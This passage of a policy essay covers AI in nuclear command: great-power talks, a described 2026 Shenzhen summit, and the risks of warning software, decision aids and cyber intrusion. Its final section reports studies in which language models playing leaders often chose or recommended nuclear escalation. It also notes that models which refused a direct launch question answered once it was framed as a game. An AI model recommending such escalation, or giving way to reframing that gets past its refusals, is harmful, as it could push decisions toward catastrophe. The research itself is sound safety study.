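Leadership in AI is also a poor criterion for choosing participants. Software that picks out missile launchers in satellite images does not require the most advanced language models, and all five armed forces can build or buy it. Britain may have more at stake than some countries with stronger AI industries. Its only nuclear weapons are on submarines, and it normally keeps one armed submarine on patrol. If better sensors and software let an opponent track that submarine, Britain would have no other kind of nuclear force to rely on, whereas the United States would still have bombers and land-based missiles.

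Officials from all five states have attended talks even in years when relations were bad, but getting them to speak frankly is harder. The United States, Britain and France are NATO allies, and British submarines carry American-built missiles, so a British official could hardly describe the whole weapons system without American consent. A Russian or Chinese official can assume that anything said to one of the three allies will reach the other two. A government is unlikely to admit in a meeting of all five that its software has failed. Smaller technical groups might do better, as they did on nuclear testing.

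The argument for a wider group is strongest in South Asia. India and Pakistan share a border, their missiles could reach each other's cities within minutes, and they fought for four days in May 2025 with missiles and drones. A rule on human control that did not apply to them would leave out one of the places where a nuclear crisis is more likely. But including them in the talks would look like recognising them as nuclear-weapon states, a status the NPT denies them. China has long declined nuclear talks with India for this reason. India rejects the treaty as discriminatory and would probably refuse to attend as a guest of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises.

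Adding the last two nuclear-armed states would be harder still. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so its officials could not explain how it commands them. North Korea would present an invitation as acceptance of its arsenal. All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member negotiating body in Geneva, but it works by consensus and has not completed a treaty since 1996. The five would do better to agree on a text among themselves and then invite the other four to make the same commitment in national declarations, which would not raise the question of their nuclear status.

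### The summit of the five that never met

A leaders' summit might give the five the political mandate that their officials lack. On 23 January 2020, at a Holocaust commemoration in Jerusalem, Putin proposed a meeting of the leaders of the five permanent members, arguing that the founders of the United Nations had a special responsibility for peace. Macron and the Chinese government supported the idea. The following month an American official said Trump was willing to attend and wanted to discuss arms control. In an essay that June, Putin thanked Xi, Macron, Trump and Boris Johnson for their support.

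The General Assembly in New York that September was the obvious occasion for the leaders to meet, but the pandemic moved most of it online and they never did. They had also wanted different meetings. Trump wanted to bring China into arms control. Putin proposed a much broader agenda, covering regional security and the world economy as well as strategic weapons, in a setting where Russia would rank with the United States and Britain and France would be present. The meeting might have produced little beyond a general statement, but all five leaders had accepted the idea of holding it, which would be difficult to repeat now.

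A leaders' meeting that includes Russia will probably have to go ahead without Britain for now, and perhaps without France, mainly because of the war in Ukraine. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said that Britain will not invite Putin to the G20 summit it is to host in Manchester, according to Teraz.sk's *Burnham* (2026). Burnham could still meet Putin in another country, but a summit of the five permanent members would give Putin more prominence than a G20 summit would.

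### The talks before Shenzhen

Trump arranged such a meeting for November 2026, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in southern China. His stated goal was denuclearisation (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that Beijing opposed putting it on the agenda (Kommersant, *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ*, 2026).

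AI seemed to offer a way round the disagreement. A week before the summit, *Исторический договор* (2026), the Russian version of a South China Morning Post report, described several weeks of three-way talks about what the leaders could agree on. Its unnamed sources said the negotiators had largely set aside Ukraine and the denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula and turned to subjects where agreement looked possible, above all the role of AI in nuclear command. Working groups had discussed AI in critical weapons systems and a joint statement against nuclear war. The Americans were also pressing for arms control among the three, but China had offered to discuss nuclear transparency instead, which one source described as simpler than full strategic stability talks.

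The same source called AI in nuclear command a safe, rather well-worn subject on which the three could easily reach a result. On this account, AI had risen up the agenda partly because the governments could not agree to discuss harder subjects. An agreement could still have had some value, but this suggests that none of them had yet made AI a priority for its own sake.

Heather Williams, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the South China Morning Post that some understanding on human control of nuclear weapons was possible, but that advance notice of missile launches would be the easiest substantive result to achieve. China had drawn criticism in July for test-firing a missile from a submarine without the customary warning to other countries. The newspaper identified Russia's position as an obstacle on AI. Russia joins general discussions of the risks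 but avoids commitments that would restrict its armed forces, and it has not openly endorsed the American and Chinese position that people should decide on nuclear use.

### Ninety minutes and four points

Xi, Trump and Putin met for about an hour and a half on 19 November in a lakeside villa. *Le texte intégral de la rencontre Xi, Trump et Poutine à Shenzhen* (Bloj, 2026) points out that this was less time than Xi and Putin had spent together beforehand. Two days before the three-way meeting, Russia had flown two nuclear-capable Tu-95 bombers to Vietnam through Japanese airspace and the air defence identification zones of South Korea and Taiwan.

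*Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes opening remarks in which each leader gave a different reason for the three to meet. Trump said they were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons. Xi spoke of preventing nuclear war and upholding the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but did not mention reductions. Putin said the three countries had won the Second World War together and so shared responsibility for peace, a reason that could also apply to Britain and France.

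Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) consists of a short preamble and four points. In the preamble, the leaders commit themselves to "maintaining strategic stability", without defining it. In the first three points, they pledge to reform the United Nations "as permanent members" of its Security Council, plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum, and warn the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. The court has had a warrant out for Putin's arrest since 2023. The fourth point covers nuclear weapons in two sentences. The leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and say that their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

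The leaders gave no date or place for this dialogue, did not say who would take part, and did not mention AI. None of the three governments has publicly explained why AI disappeared from the text. Russian reluctance is a plausible reason, but the text also omits missile launches and transparency, so the leaders may have left out everything specific. Or the newspaper's sources may have been describing working-group ideas that never reached the leaders. Reuters reported that Trump said he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. The subject may be easier for two governments than for three, though one remark by Trump is thin evidence.

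At the White House the next day, Trump called the text a "first-of-its-kind trilateral peace declaration" in which the three had formally agreed that nuclear conflict must never happen, according to Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous* (2026). The trilateral format was new, but the five leaders' statement of January 2022 already contained the sentence on nuclear war, and also covered disarmament and safeguards against unauthorised use. The Shenzhen text covers neither, and its only real addition is a promise of dialogue among the three.

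Even that promise leaves China room to avoid separate three-way talks. "The three countries will conduct a dialogue" most naturally means with one another, but the wording does not exclude Britain and France. Beijing already treats the P5 process as a substitute for direct talks with Washington, and it could claim that continuing to attend P5 meetings fulfills the promise it made in Shenzhen.

### Reactions, and the weeks that followed

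Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, was more positive and said that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. His remark is the only public indication of who might arrange the dialogue.

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, played down the meeting's importance, according to RTL's *Une diplomatie de la communication et de l'affichage* (2026). The political scientist Bertrand Badie disagreed and saw Europe's absence as a sign that the continent was becoming marginal. Barrot had an institutional reason to be dismissive, because a successful three-power channel would have taken over the strategic stability talks that France had put on its own agenda as chair of the P5 process.

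Macron and Burnham spent the day of the summit in Berlin, where they and the German chancellor co-chaired a meeting of Ukraine's supporters (Élysée, *Réunion de la Coalition des volontaires à Berlin*, 2026). In London, the Conservative opposition leader, Kemi Badenoch, called the summit disturbing and said Trump, Putin and Xi looked as if they were trying to carve up the world (Self, *Kemi Badenoch calls Trump-Putin-Xi summit ‘disturbing’*, 2026). She wanted to know "where we fit in all of this", which is a fair question about the nuclear dialogue too. The fear of a carve-up goes well beyond the declaration, which divides no territory and does not mention Ukraine.

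Arms control specialists cautiously welcomed the nuclear sentences. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the reaffirmation positive but said, "We need much more than rhetoric." Bonnie Glaser, in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral*, considers the promised dialogue the most consequential part of the text, because discussing risk would require less of China than discussing reductions. Glaser suggests that the dialogue cover crisis communication, doctrine, nuclear testing and the dangers of new technologies. The last could include AI, although Glaser does not name it. Jonathan Eyal of RUSI focused more on the passage on international courts and concluded that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer". That reading matters for the nuclear talks because other states are less likely to adopt a rule on AI if they believe the powers that wrote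 it are mainly exempting themselves from rules.

By early December the three governments had not announced a date for the dialogue. Their leaders' next chance to meet is the G20 summit in Florida later that month. Trump will probably see Xi there, and Putin has said he will consider attending, according to an earlier version of the Reuters report, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

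Relations between Russia and the two European powers meanwhile worsened. On 4 December Moscow summoned the British and French ambassadors over a call that both governments say never took place. In *A joint statement from Downing Street and the Élysée Palace* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the two governments accused Russia of disinformation and told it to stop its "irresponsible nuclear threats". France, as chair, has to convene the next P5 meeting, with Russia attending. Officials of the five have met during worse disputes and could do so again, but the quarrel makes a meeting of ministers or leaders less likely.

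### Three powers or five

A three-power channel has political authority that the P5 process lacks. After meeting, Trump, Xi and Putin can order their officials to exchange specific information. Their countries hold about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads and include the two leading AI powers and the country most reluctant to accept limits on AI in nuclear command. The three presidents can also meet without waiting for Britain and France to decide how much contact with Russia is acceptable.

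The three-way format is less comfortable for China. It has by far the smallest arsenal of the three, and an American president who calls the meeting a denuclearisation summit will keep drawing attention to that arsenal's growth. The P5 process also includes Britain and France, which have fewer warheads than China and share its objection to early cuts, so a Chinese official may find it easier to explain a warning system or a doctrine there. However, Xi gained standing from hosting the American and Russian presidents, and Beijing may come to value the smaller group for that prestige.

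Leaving out Britain and France also makes Russia's complaint about their weapons harder to resolve. The three could agree on a rule for AI in nuclear command, but Moscow could later refuse to apply it until the two European powers did the same. London and Paris might resist a text they had not helped write, even one that matched their own policy. Other NPT members would also lose something, because the P5 process, though they find it secretive, produces national reports and takes place under a treaty with regular conferences. The Shenzhen dialogue's only connection to the treaty is its reference to preventing proliferation.

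A commitment to human control depends more on Russia's participation than on how many states take part, because the other four have all said in some form that people should decide on nuclear use. A meeting of the United States, Russia and China would be a reasonable place to seek Russia's agreement, particularly while Britain and France are barely talking to Moscow. The two could help draft the text before it became final, and all five could then adopt the same wording. But technical work on tracking submarines or testing warning software would need British and French experts from the start, because it directly involves their countries' forces.

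## How military AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war

Officials in the talks will need to know which uses of AI make nuclear war more or less likely. Public debate tends to start with a computer that launches missiles on its own. According to Perry World House, governments have found that use relatively easy to disavow, although they have not formally renounced it.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. The basic logic dates from the Cold War. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but it becomes easier to believe if the leader has given up the power to call off the attack. However, a machine that nobody can stop would also respond to a false alarm, so it would make crises less stable even if it increased a state's bargaining power.

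Many specialists worry more about AI that has no authority over nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, suggests in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that the most serious dangers may come from software that changes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions. Such software can affect a nuclear decision at almost every step from sensor to order, and some of it could also prevent a mistake.

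### Warnings that are wrong or forged

Early-warning software might classify a harmless event, such as a space launch, as a missile attack. Older software can make the same mistake, but machine learning adds new ways to fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) explains that a model may perform badly when conditions differ from those in its training data, that changes to its input too small for a person to notice can cause mistakes, and that an attacker who alters the training data can plant errors in advance. Unfamiliar conditions are hard to avoid in nuclear warning because no country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train their models on test launches and simulations.

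A false warning threatens crisis stability only if it gets past the other sensors and the duty officers, and the government is prepared to fire before the first warheads land. A government that intends to wait for confirmed explosions can learn that the alarm was false before it fires.

An outsider might also forge a warning. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) considers how AI might help a third party draw two nuclear powers into fighting each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) gives the example of fake audio or video in which a political or military leader appears to make a statement during a crisis. Officials who can telephone the other side can ask whether the statement is real, so such a forgery is most dangerous between governments without a reliable hotline.

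### Why a second alarm may add nothing

How much an alarm should worry a leader depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how good the sensor is. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given period is 1 in 10,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, since governments keep the real ones secret.

In a million such periods there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. In the other 999,900 periods it would give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of some 1,099 alarms would be genuine, so an alarm means about a 9 per cent chance of attack. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

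(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

If a second sensor were equally good and fully independent, both sensors would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, but they would give a false alarm together only about once in the million periods. If both sound, the chance of an attack is therefore about 99 per cent. This is why warning systems use both satellites and radars.

Suppose instead that both sensors depend on one AI model, and that whenever the first gives a false alarm, the second does too. The duty officers see two alarms, but the chance of an attack is still about 9 per cent.

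The same arithmetic covers some less extreme cases.

| Situation | Chance that the alarm means an attack |
|---|---|
| One sensor | 9% |
| Two independent sensors, both sounding | 99% |
| Two sensors that depend on one model and fail together | 9% |
| Two sensors with a tenth of their false alarms in common | 49% |
| One sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 50% |
| One sensor, in a crisis when the chance of attack is already 1 in 100 | 91% |

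In practice, warning sensors are probably partly dependent. A satellite and a radar have little in common physically, but a program that merges their data could give them a shared weakness. In this example, if a shared fault causes only one false alarm in ten, near-certainty falls to an even chance.

The table also shows that cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise the chance that a single alarm is real from 9 per cent to 50, whereas a sensor that caught every attack would raise it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Several software projects aim to reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch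 with records of earlier ones, or spot odd readings from a broken sensor. This last use is promising because, as Agahi notes, technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms.

Software that checks for false missile tracks helps only if it does not also discard real missiles and its developers can show that it works. Proving that false alarms have fallen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of realistic trials. The checking software must also be independent of the software it checks.

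The last row of the table concerns political judgement. The 1 in 10,000 and the 1 in 100 are leaders' estimates of the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds, which a sensor cannot supply. If a forged video or a slanted intelligence summary convinces leaders that an attack is a hundred times more likely than they had thought, the same weak alarm becomes persuasive even though the sensor has not changed.

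### Advice that narrows what leaders see

*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025) divides decision-support systems into those that organise data, those that predict events and those that recommend action. Recommendations are the obvious danger, but accurate information can also mislead. For example, a map could correctly mark every missile launcher that has left its base, yet make an attack look likely because it doesn't show that the same units hold an exercise every autumn.

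Software can calculate where a missile will land because physics determines the answer. In mid-2025 SIPRI judged software much less reliable at inferring intentions, since the same troop movements may be part of a bluff, a drill or a war. Newer models may do better, but there is no record of past nuclear attacks to check their forecasts against.

People also tend to accept a machine's output, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop in February 2025 cited research in which people followed a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to. They also feared that officers who rely on software will gradually lose the ability to work without it. Researchers have begun to test how people and language models behave in simulated crises.

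Military AI most threatens crisis stability when leaders depend on a single account of events and have neither the time nor the independent advisers to question it. According to SIPRI, the leaders of France, Russia and the United States can each order a nuclear strike alone, whereas China may require a collective decision. A collective decision gives some protection against one person's misjudgement, but much less if every member of the group has read the same AI-written summary, just as two sensors are little better than one when both rely on the same model.

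The software could also widen a leader's view if used differently. Some of the workshop's participants thought it could offset human bias by presenting a more balanced analysis. A tool could list innocent explanations for a rival's movements every time it reports them. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has asked for related safeguards. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed in September 2026, requires that software combining data on space and missile threats show its reasoning, its data sources and a confidence score. Such scores help only if they are accurate, meaning that about nine in ten alerts marked 90 per cent turn out to be right. Developers can test that far more easily for satellite movements than for nuclear attacks.

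### Less time to decide, or more

AI could speed up a war until leaders feel they have to keep pace. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on software built for conventional operations. If one side can choose new targets within seconds, the other side's leaders have reason to fear losing radars, command posts or missile bases before they have met. They might then authorise local commanders to act sooner, or raise the alert level of their nuclear forces.

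Delay has some value in a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, reports one panellist's argument that slow human channels, such as diplomacy, help calm a confrontation. Most American military planners treat delay as a defect. In 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, told senators that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", though always under human authority.

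Faster software could nonetheless give leaders more time. If it cut an assessment from four minutes to one, a president with eight minutes to decide would have eleven. But commanders would have to give the saved minutes to the president instead of using them to launch earlier. Participants in the 2025 workshop saw more decision time as a main aim of AI in nuclear command, but some warned that quick analysis could encourage quick decisions.

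As with false warnings, the danger to crisis stability is greatest for countries that keep missiles ready to launch on warning, and SIPRI names Russia and the United States as examples. Giving up that policy could give their leaders more time than any software would. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments compare AI with changes in doctrine and simpler technical upgrades before adopting it.

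### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could affect both halves of strategic stability by making hidden weapons easier to find. Software that combines satellite images, radar and underwater sound might reveal the positions of mobile launchers and missile submarines. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) warn in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that better tracking, together with AI-guided conventional missiles, could tempt a state to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. The state might fire its weapons for fear of losing them, and in peacetime the same fear is a reason to build more.

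A disarming strike, however, has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and its rival has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 20 is about 12 per cent (0.9^20), and on average two launchers survive. The rival would also need to know all the positions at the same moment and have enough weapons close by. A smaller force has less margin. Britain normally keeps a single submarine on patrol, so a rival with a 90 per cent chance of destroying it would have a 90 per cent chance of destroying the whole force at sea, though a submarine is much harder to find than a mobile launcher.

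SIPRI similarly expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term and smaller ones to become more vulnerable. China's arsenal falls between the two. SIPRI thinks China is probably expanding it partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons, which are becoming more autonomous. Experts at the 2025 workshop noted that Chinese submarines are comparatively loud, but also that China could use AI to predict where American sensors will be pointed and move its launchers out of the way.

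Military AI is likely to affect arms-race stability well before it affects any crisis, because states can react to a capability before it works. If Beijing believes that American software may be able to find its launchers in ten years, it has a reason to build more of them now, and the Pentagon will count the new launchers as a threat whether or not the software ever works.

Much the same software could help verify arms control. Shanahan lists the monitoring of agreements among AI's possible stabilising effects, and the 2026 roundtable placed some verification work among the lower-risk uses. A program could search thousands of satellite images for new silos or count the bombers at declared bases, leaving analysts to examine only the doubtful cases. It would need reliable data to check against, such as declarations or inspections. It would also need an agreement to verify, and no nuclear powers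 have had one covering their long-range forces since New START expired.

A state that lets others count its mobile missiles may also be helping them to target those missiles. But an inspector can count launchers in pictures that are a week old, whereas a targeting officer has to know where each launcher is now. An agreement could use this difference by having states exchange delayed images or display their launchers at fixed times, as American and Soviet treaties once required for some mobile missiles.

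### Cyber operations against nuclear command

AI can search software for weaknesses much faster than people can. A weakness in a nuclear network could let an intruder block a warning, insert a false one or stop an order from getting through. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) cites a report from the same month by the AI company Anthropic, which gives evidence that states and other groups have tried to use advanced AI for cyber and military purposes.

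A cyberattack could lead to nuclear escalation that the attacker did not intend. SIPRI describes an attack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker may only want to disrupt conventional operations, but the victim may respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. Spying creates the same risk, because a program planted to read messages can often be used to delete them too. A government that found such a program in its nuclear communications during a crisis would have to guess its purpose, and the safest course for its forces would be to assume it was meant for an attack.

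Intrusion into nuclear networks is chiefly a crisis-stability problem. The danger arises when an intruder can reach the network, the victim notices, and tension is high enough for the victim to assume the worst. Age and isolation offer some protection, because many American nuclear systems are too old to run AI and an attacker on the internet cannot easily reach equipment that isn't connected to it. Modernisation will remove some of that protection. AI tools inside these systems would also become targets, since an intruder could corrupt their results, extract secret data from them or shut them down at a critical moment.

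Defenders can use AI to look for the same weaknesses. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) names NC3 cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon is still making progress with AI. This helps the defender only if engineers can repair a flaw before an intruder finds it, which is hard in nuclear systems because every change needs careful testing. Still, this is one of the more convincing benefits, because the defender can inspect the equipment directly and the attacker usually cannot.

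### Conventional systems that feed nuclear decisions

Shanahan's main concern is AI used outside nuclear command. A language model might help an intelligence unit summarise reports from a conventional war. An analyst then uses the summary in a wider assessment, and a planner draws on that assessment to prepare options for the president. By then, nobody remembers that the original summary came from a machine. An error could pass through several offices, and people could trust it more at each step. Shanahan wants American leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI, which produces text or images, contributes to an assessment behind nuclear options.

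Armed forces already rely on AI for conventional intelligence. Agahi reports that the US military used it in the 2026 war against Iran to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the targeting process. On 28 February, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning about acting on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. A nuclear planner given an equally poor assessment might have less time to check it.

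Conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces directly. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could lead the country to use nuclear weapons.

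Russia did not respond to those strikes with nuclear weapons, so damage to nuclear-related sites does not automatically cause escalation. Moscow knew who had attacked and could see that the strikes left most of its arsenal intact. The risk to crisis stability would be higher if the attacker were another nuclear power, if the damage blinded a large part of the warning system, or if the victim could not tell whether more strikes were coming. Better conventional intelligence could lower the risk in such a case, for instance by showing that aircraft approaching a missile base are headed elsewhere.

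### What outsiders know about AI in the five arsenals

Most public information about AI in nuclear command systems concerns the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American military has for years used narrow AI tools to process intercepted signals and early-warning data. Some of these tools are older, rule-based software that merges data from several command centres. In 2025 the Federation thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning for further tasks, but it could not establish whether generative AI had any role. The American nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) consists of more than 200 programmes, many of them running on outdated equipment, which slows the adoption of AI.

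Shanahan wrote three months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. The two accounts appear to contradict each other, probably largely because of differing definitions. The Federation counts software that follows written rules as AI, but not everyone does, and early-warning analysis may count as part of nuclear command or as support for it. Officials who agreed to keep "AI" out of "nuclear command" without defining either term could have the same disagreement.

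Reports from 2026 add a few details:

- Scharre and Depp said in June that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.
- In August TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* described plans for an AI interface to the maintenance data for Minuteman III missiles, which the Air Force keeps in some 60 disconnected systems.
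- In September the DIU call for proposals set a limit of five seconds between the arrival of data on a missile or space threat and its display, with a goal of two. The software should support workflows in which an analyst takes part, a person merely supervises, or no one intervenes.

The call does not mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents it as a project for missile defence, where interceptors may indeed have only seconds. But the same satellites and radars often serve both missile defence and nuclear warning. A tool the Pentagon buys for missile defence could therefore shape nuclear warnings without any formal decision to put AI in NC3.

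Much less is public about the other four. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly travel autonomously once launched. Its older Perimeter system, which can reportedly pass on launch orders if an attack has killed the leadership, predates modern AI. Chinese military writers discuss "intelligent" warfare at length, but specialists at the 2025 workshop had little public information about AI in China's nuclear command. Neither Britain nor France has published a list of the software its nuclear forces use. Even the US State Department sought outside help, commissioning *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) to examine how the United States, Russia and China were using AI in this field.

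Secrecy protects nuclear forces, but it also leads rivals to assume the worst. According to the workshop's participants, China and the United States each suspect the other of combining AI and nuclear weapons in ways that could harm them. A government might even believe that its opponent has connected early-warning sensors to an automatic launch system. It would then have reason to strike early in a crisis or automate its own response, even if no such system existed.

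## Testing those risks against experiments and past false alarms

Officials who want evidence about these risks have to rely on substitutes, because nobody can run a trial nuclear crisis and governments do not publish tests of their warning software. Researchers have asked language models, the software behind chatbots, to play national leaders in invented crises, and have measured how people respond to advice from a machine. Historians have reconstructed several occasions when warning systems reported attacks that were not happening.

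### Language models as national leaders

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming figure, from a tournament at King's College London in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games. These weapons are meant for striking military targets in a local war. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each of the 329 turns, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

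Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. Under Payne's rules, any nuclear move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The step above a nuclear threat was a tactical strike, so accidents may also account for some of the tactical strikes.

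The rules and instructions probably caused much of the rest. The side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and enough territory won the game. Threats of all-out attack counted for less until one side had used a tactical weapon. A game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so one side could win by attacking first. In one scenario the models were told that backing down would make their allies defect, and in another that the side striking first would "likely survive and dominate". No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. But under these rules a concession usually lost territory and a surrender lost the game, so this is weak evidence about whether a model would advise compromise in a real crisis.

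Payne answers that the models behaved very differently on identical instructions, so the instructions cannot have dictated the outcome. Identical instructions indeed cannot explain the differences between models. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear warnings in 40 turns. But rules that reward escalation can still make all the models escalate more. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

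A much larger test in August 2026 produced a far lower figure. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios written by international relations experts to eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2. Varying the country that the model was advising, adding sentences to some versions and asking every question five times gave about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

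The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Payne counted the games in which nuclear weapons were used, while Jensen and colleagues counted the individual answers that chose nuclear use. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision, the chance of at least one nuclear use in a game of that length would be about 47 per cent (1 − 0.98^31). This difference in counting could therefore explain a good part of the gap, and Payne's rules and the pressure of repeated confrontation could explain the rest.

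For a tool that advises leaders, inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. When a model was asked the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two advisers could therefore ask the same question and one get a nuclear threat, the other a conventional one. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, however. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of cases.

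The answers also depended on which state the models were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this may reflect real differences in doctrine. The pattern may also not be stable, since *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier test, covering foreign policy more broadly, in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States. Wording had a smaller effect. Telling the model that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear options by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models.

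A test's format can mislead. In a separate set of yes-or-no questions, GLM and Gemini answered about 70 per cent of the time that a state should not cooperate with an arms control agreement. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a small sample, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Format also affects refusals. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models declined to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. The language of the question also changed some models' recommendations.

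Concern about models escalating goes back to two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight fictional nations in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, though nuclear use was rare. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be. The comparison with humans is valuable because neither of the 2026 studies has one.

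An official could cite this research as a reason to test any advisory model repeatedly, with different wording and countries, before leaders see its output. The research doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often a model would recommend nuclear use when used by a government, because a government would supply its own instructions, documents and tools, and would probably use newer models.

### People with a machine adviser

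If a person makes the final decision, a bad recommendation is dangerous only if that person accepts it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people do, using about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including all five powers, though the Chinese and Russian samples covered only city dwellers. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then saw a sometimes incorrect opinion said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer, which they did 23 per cent of the time.

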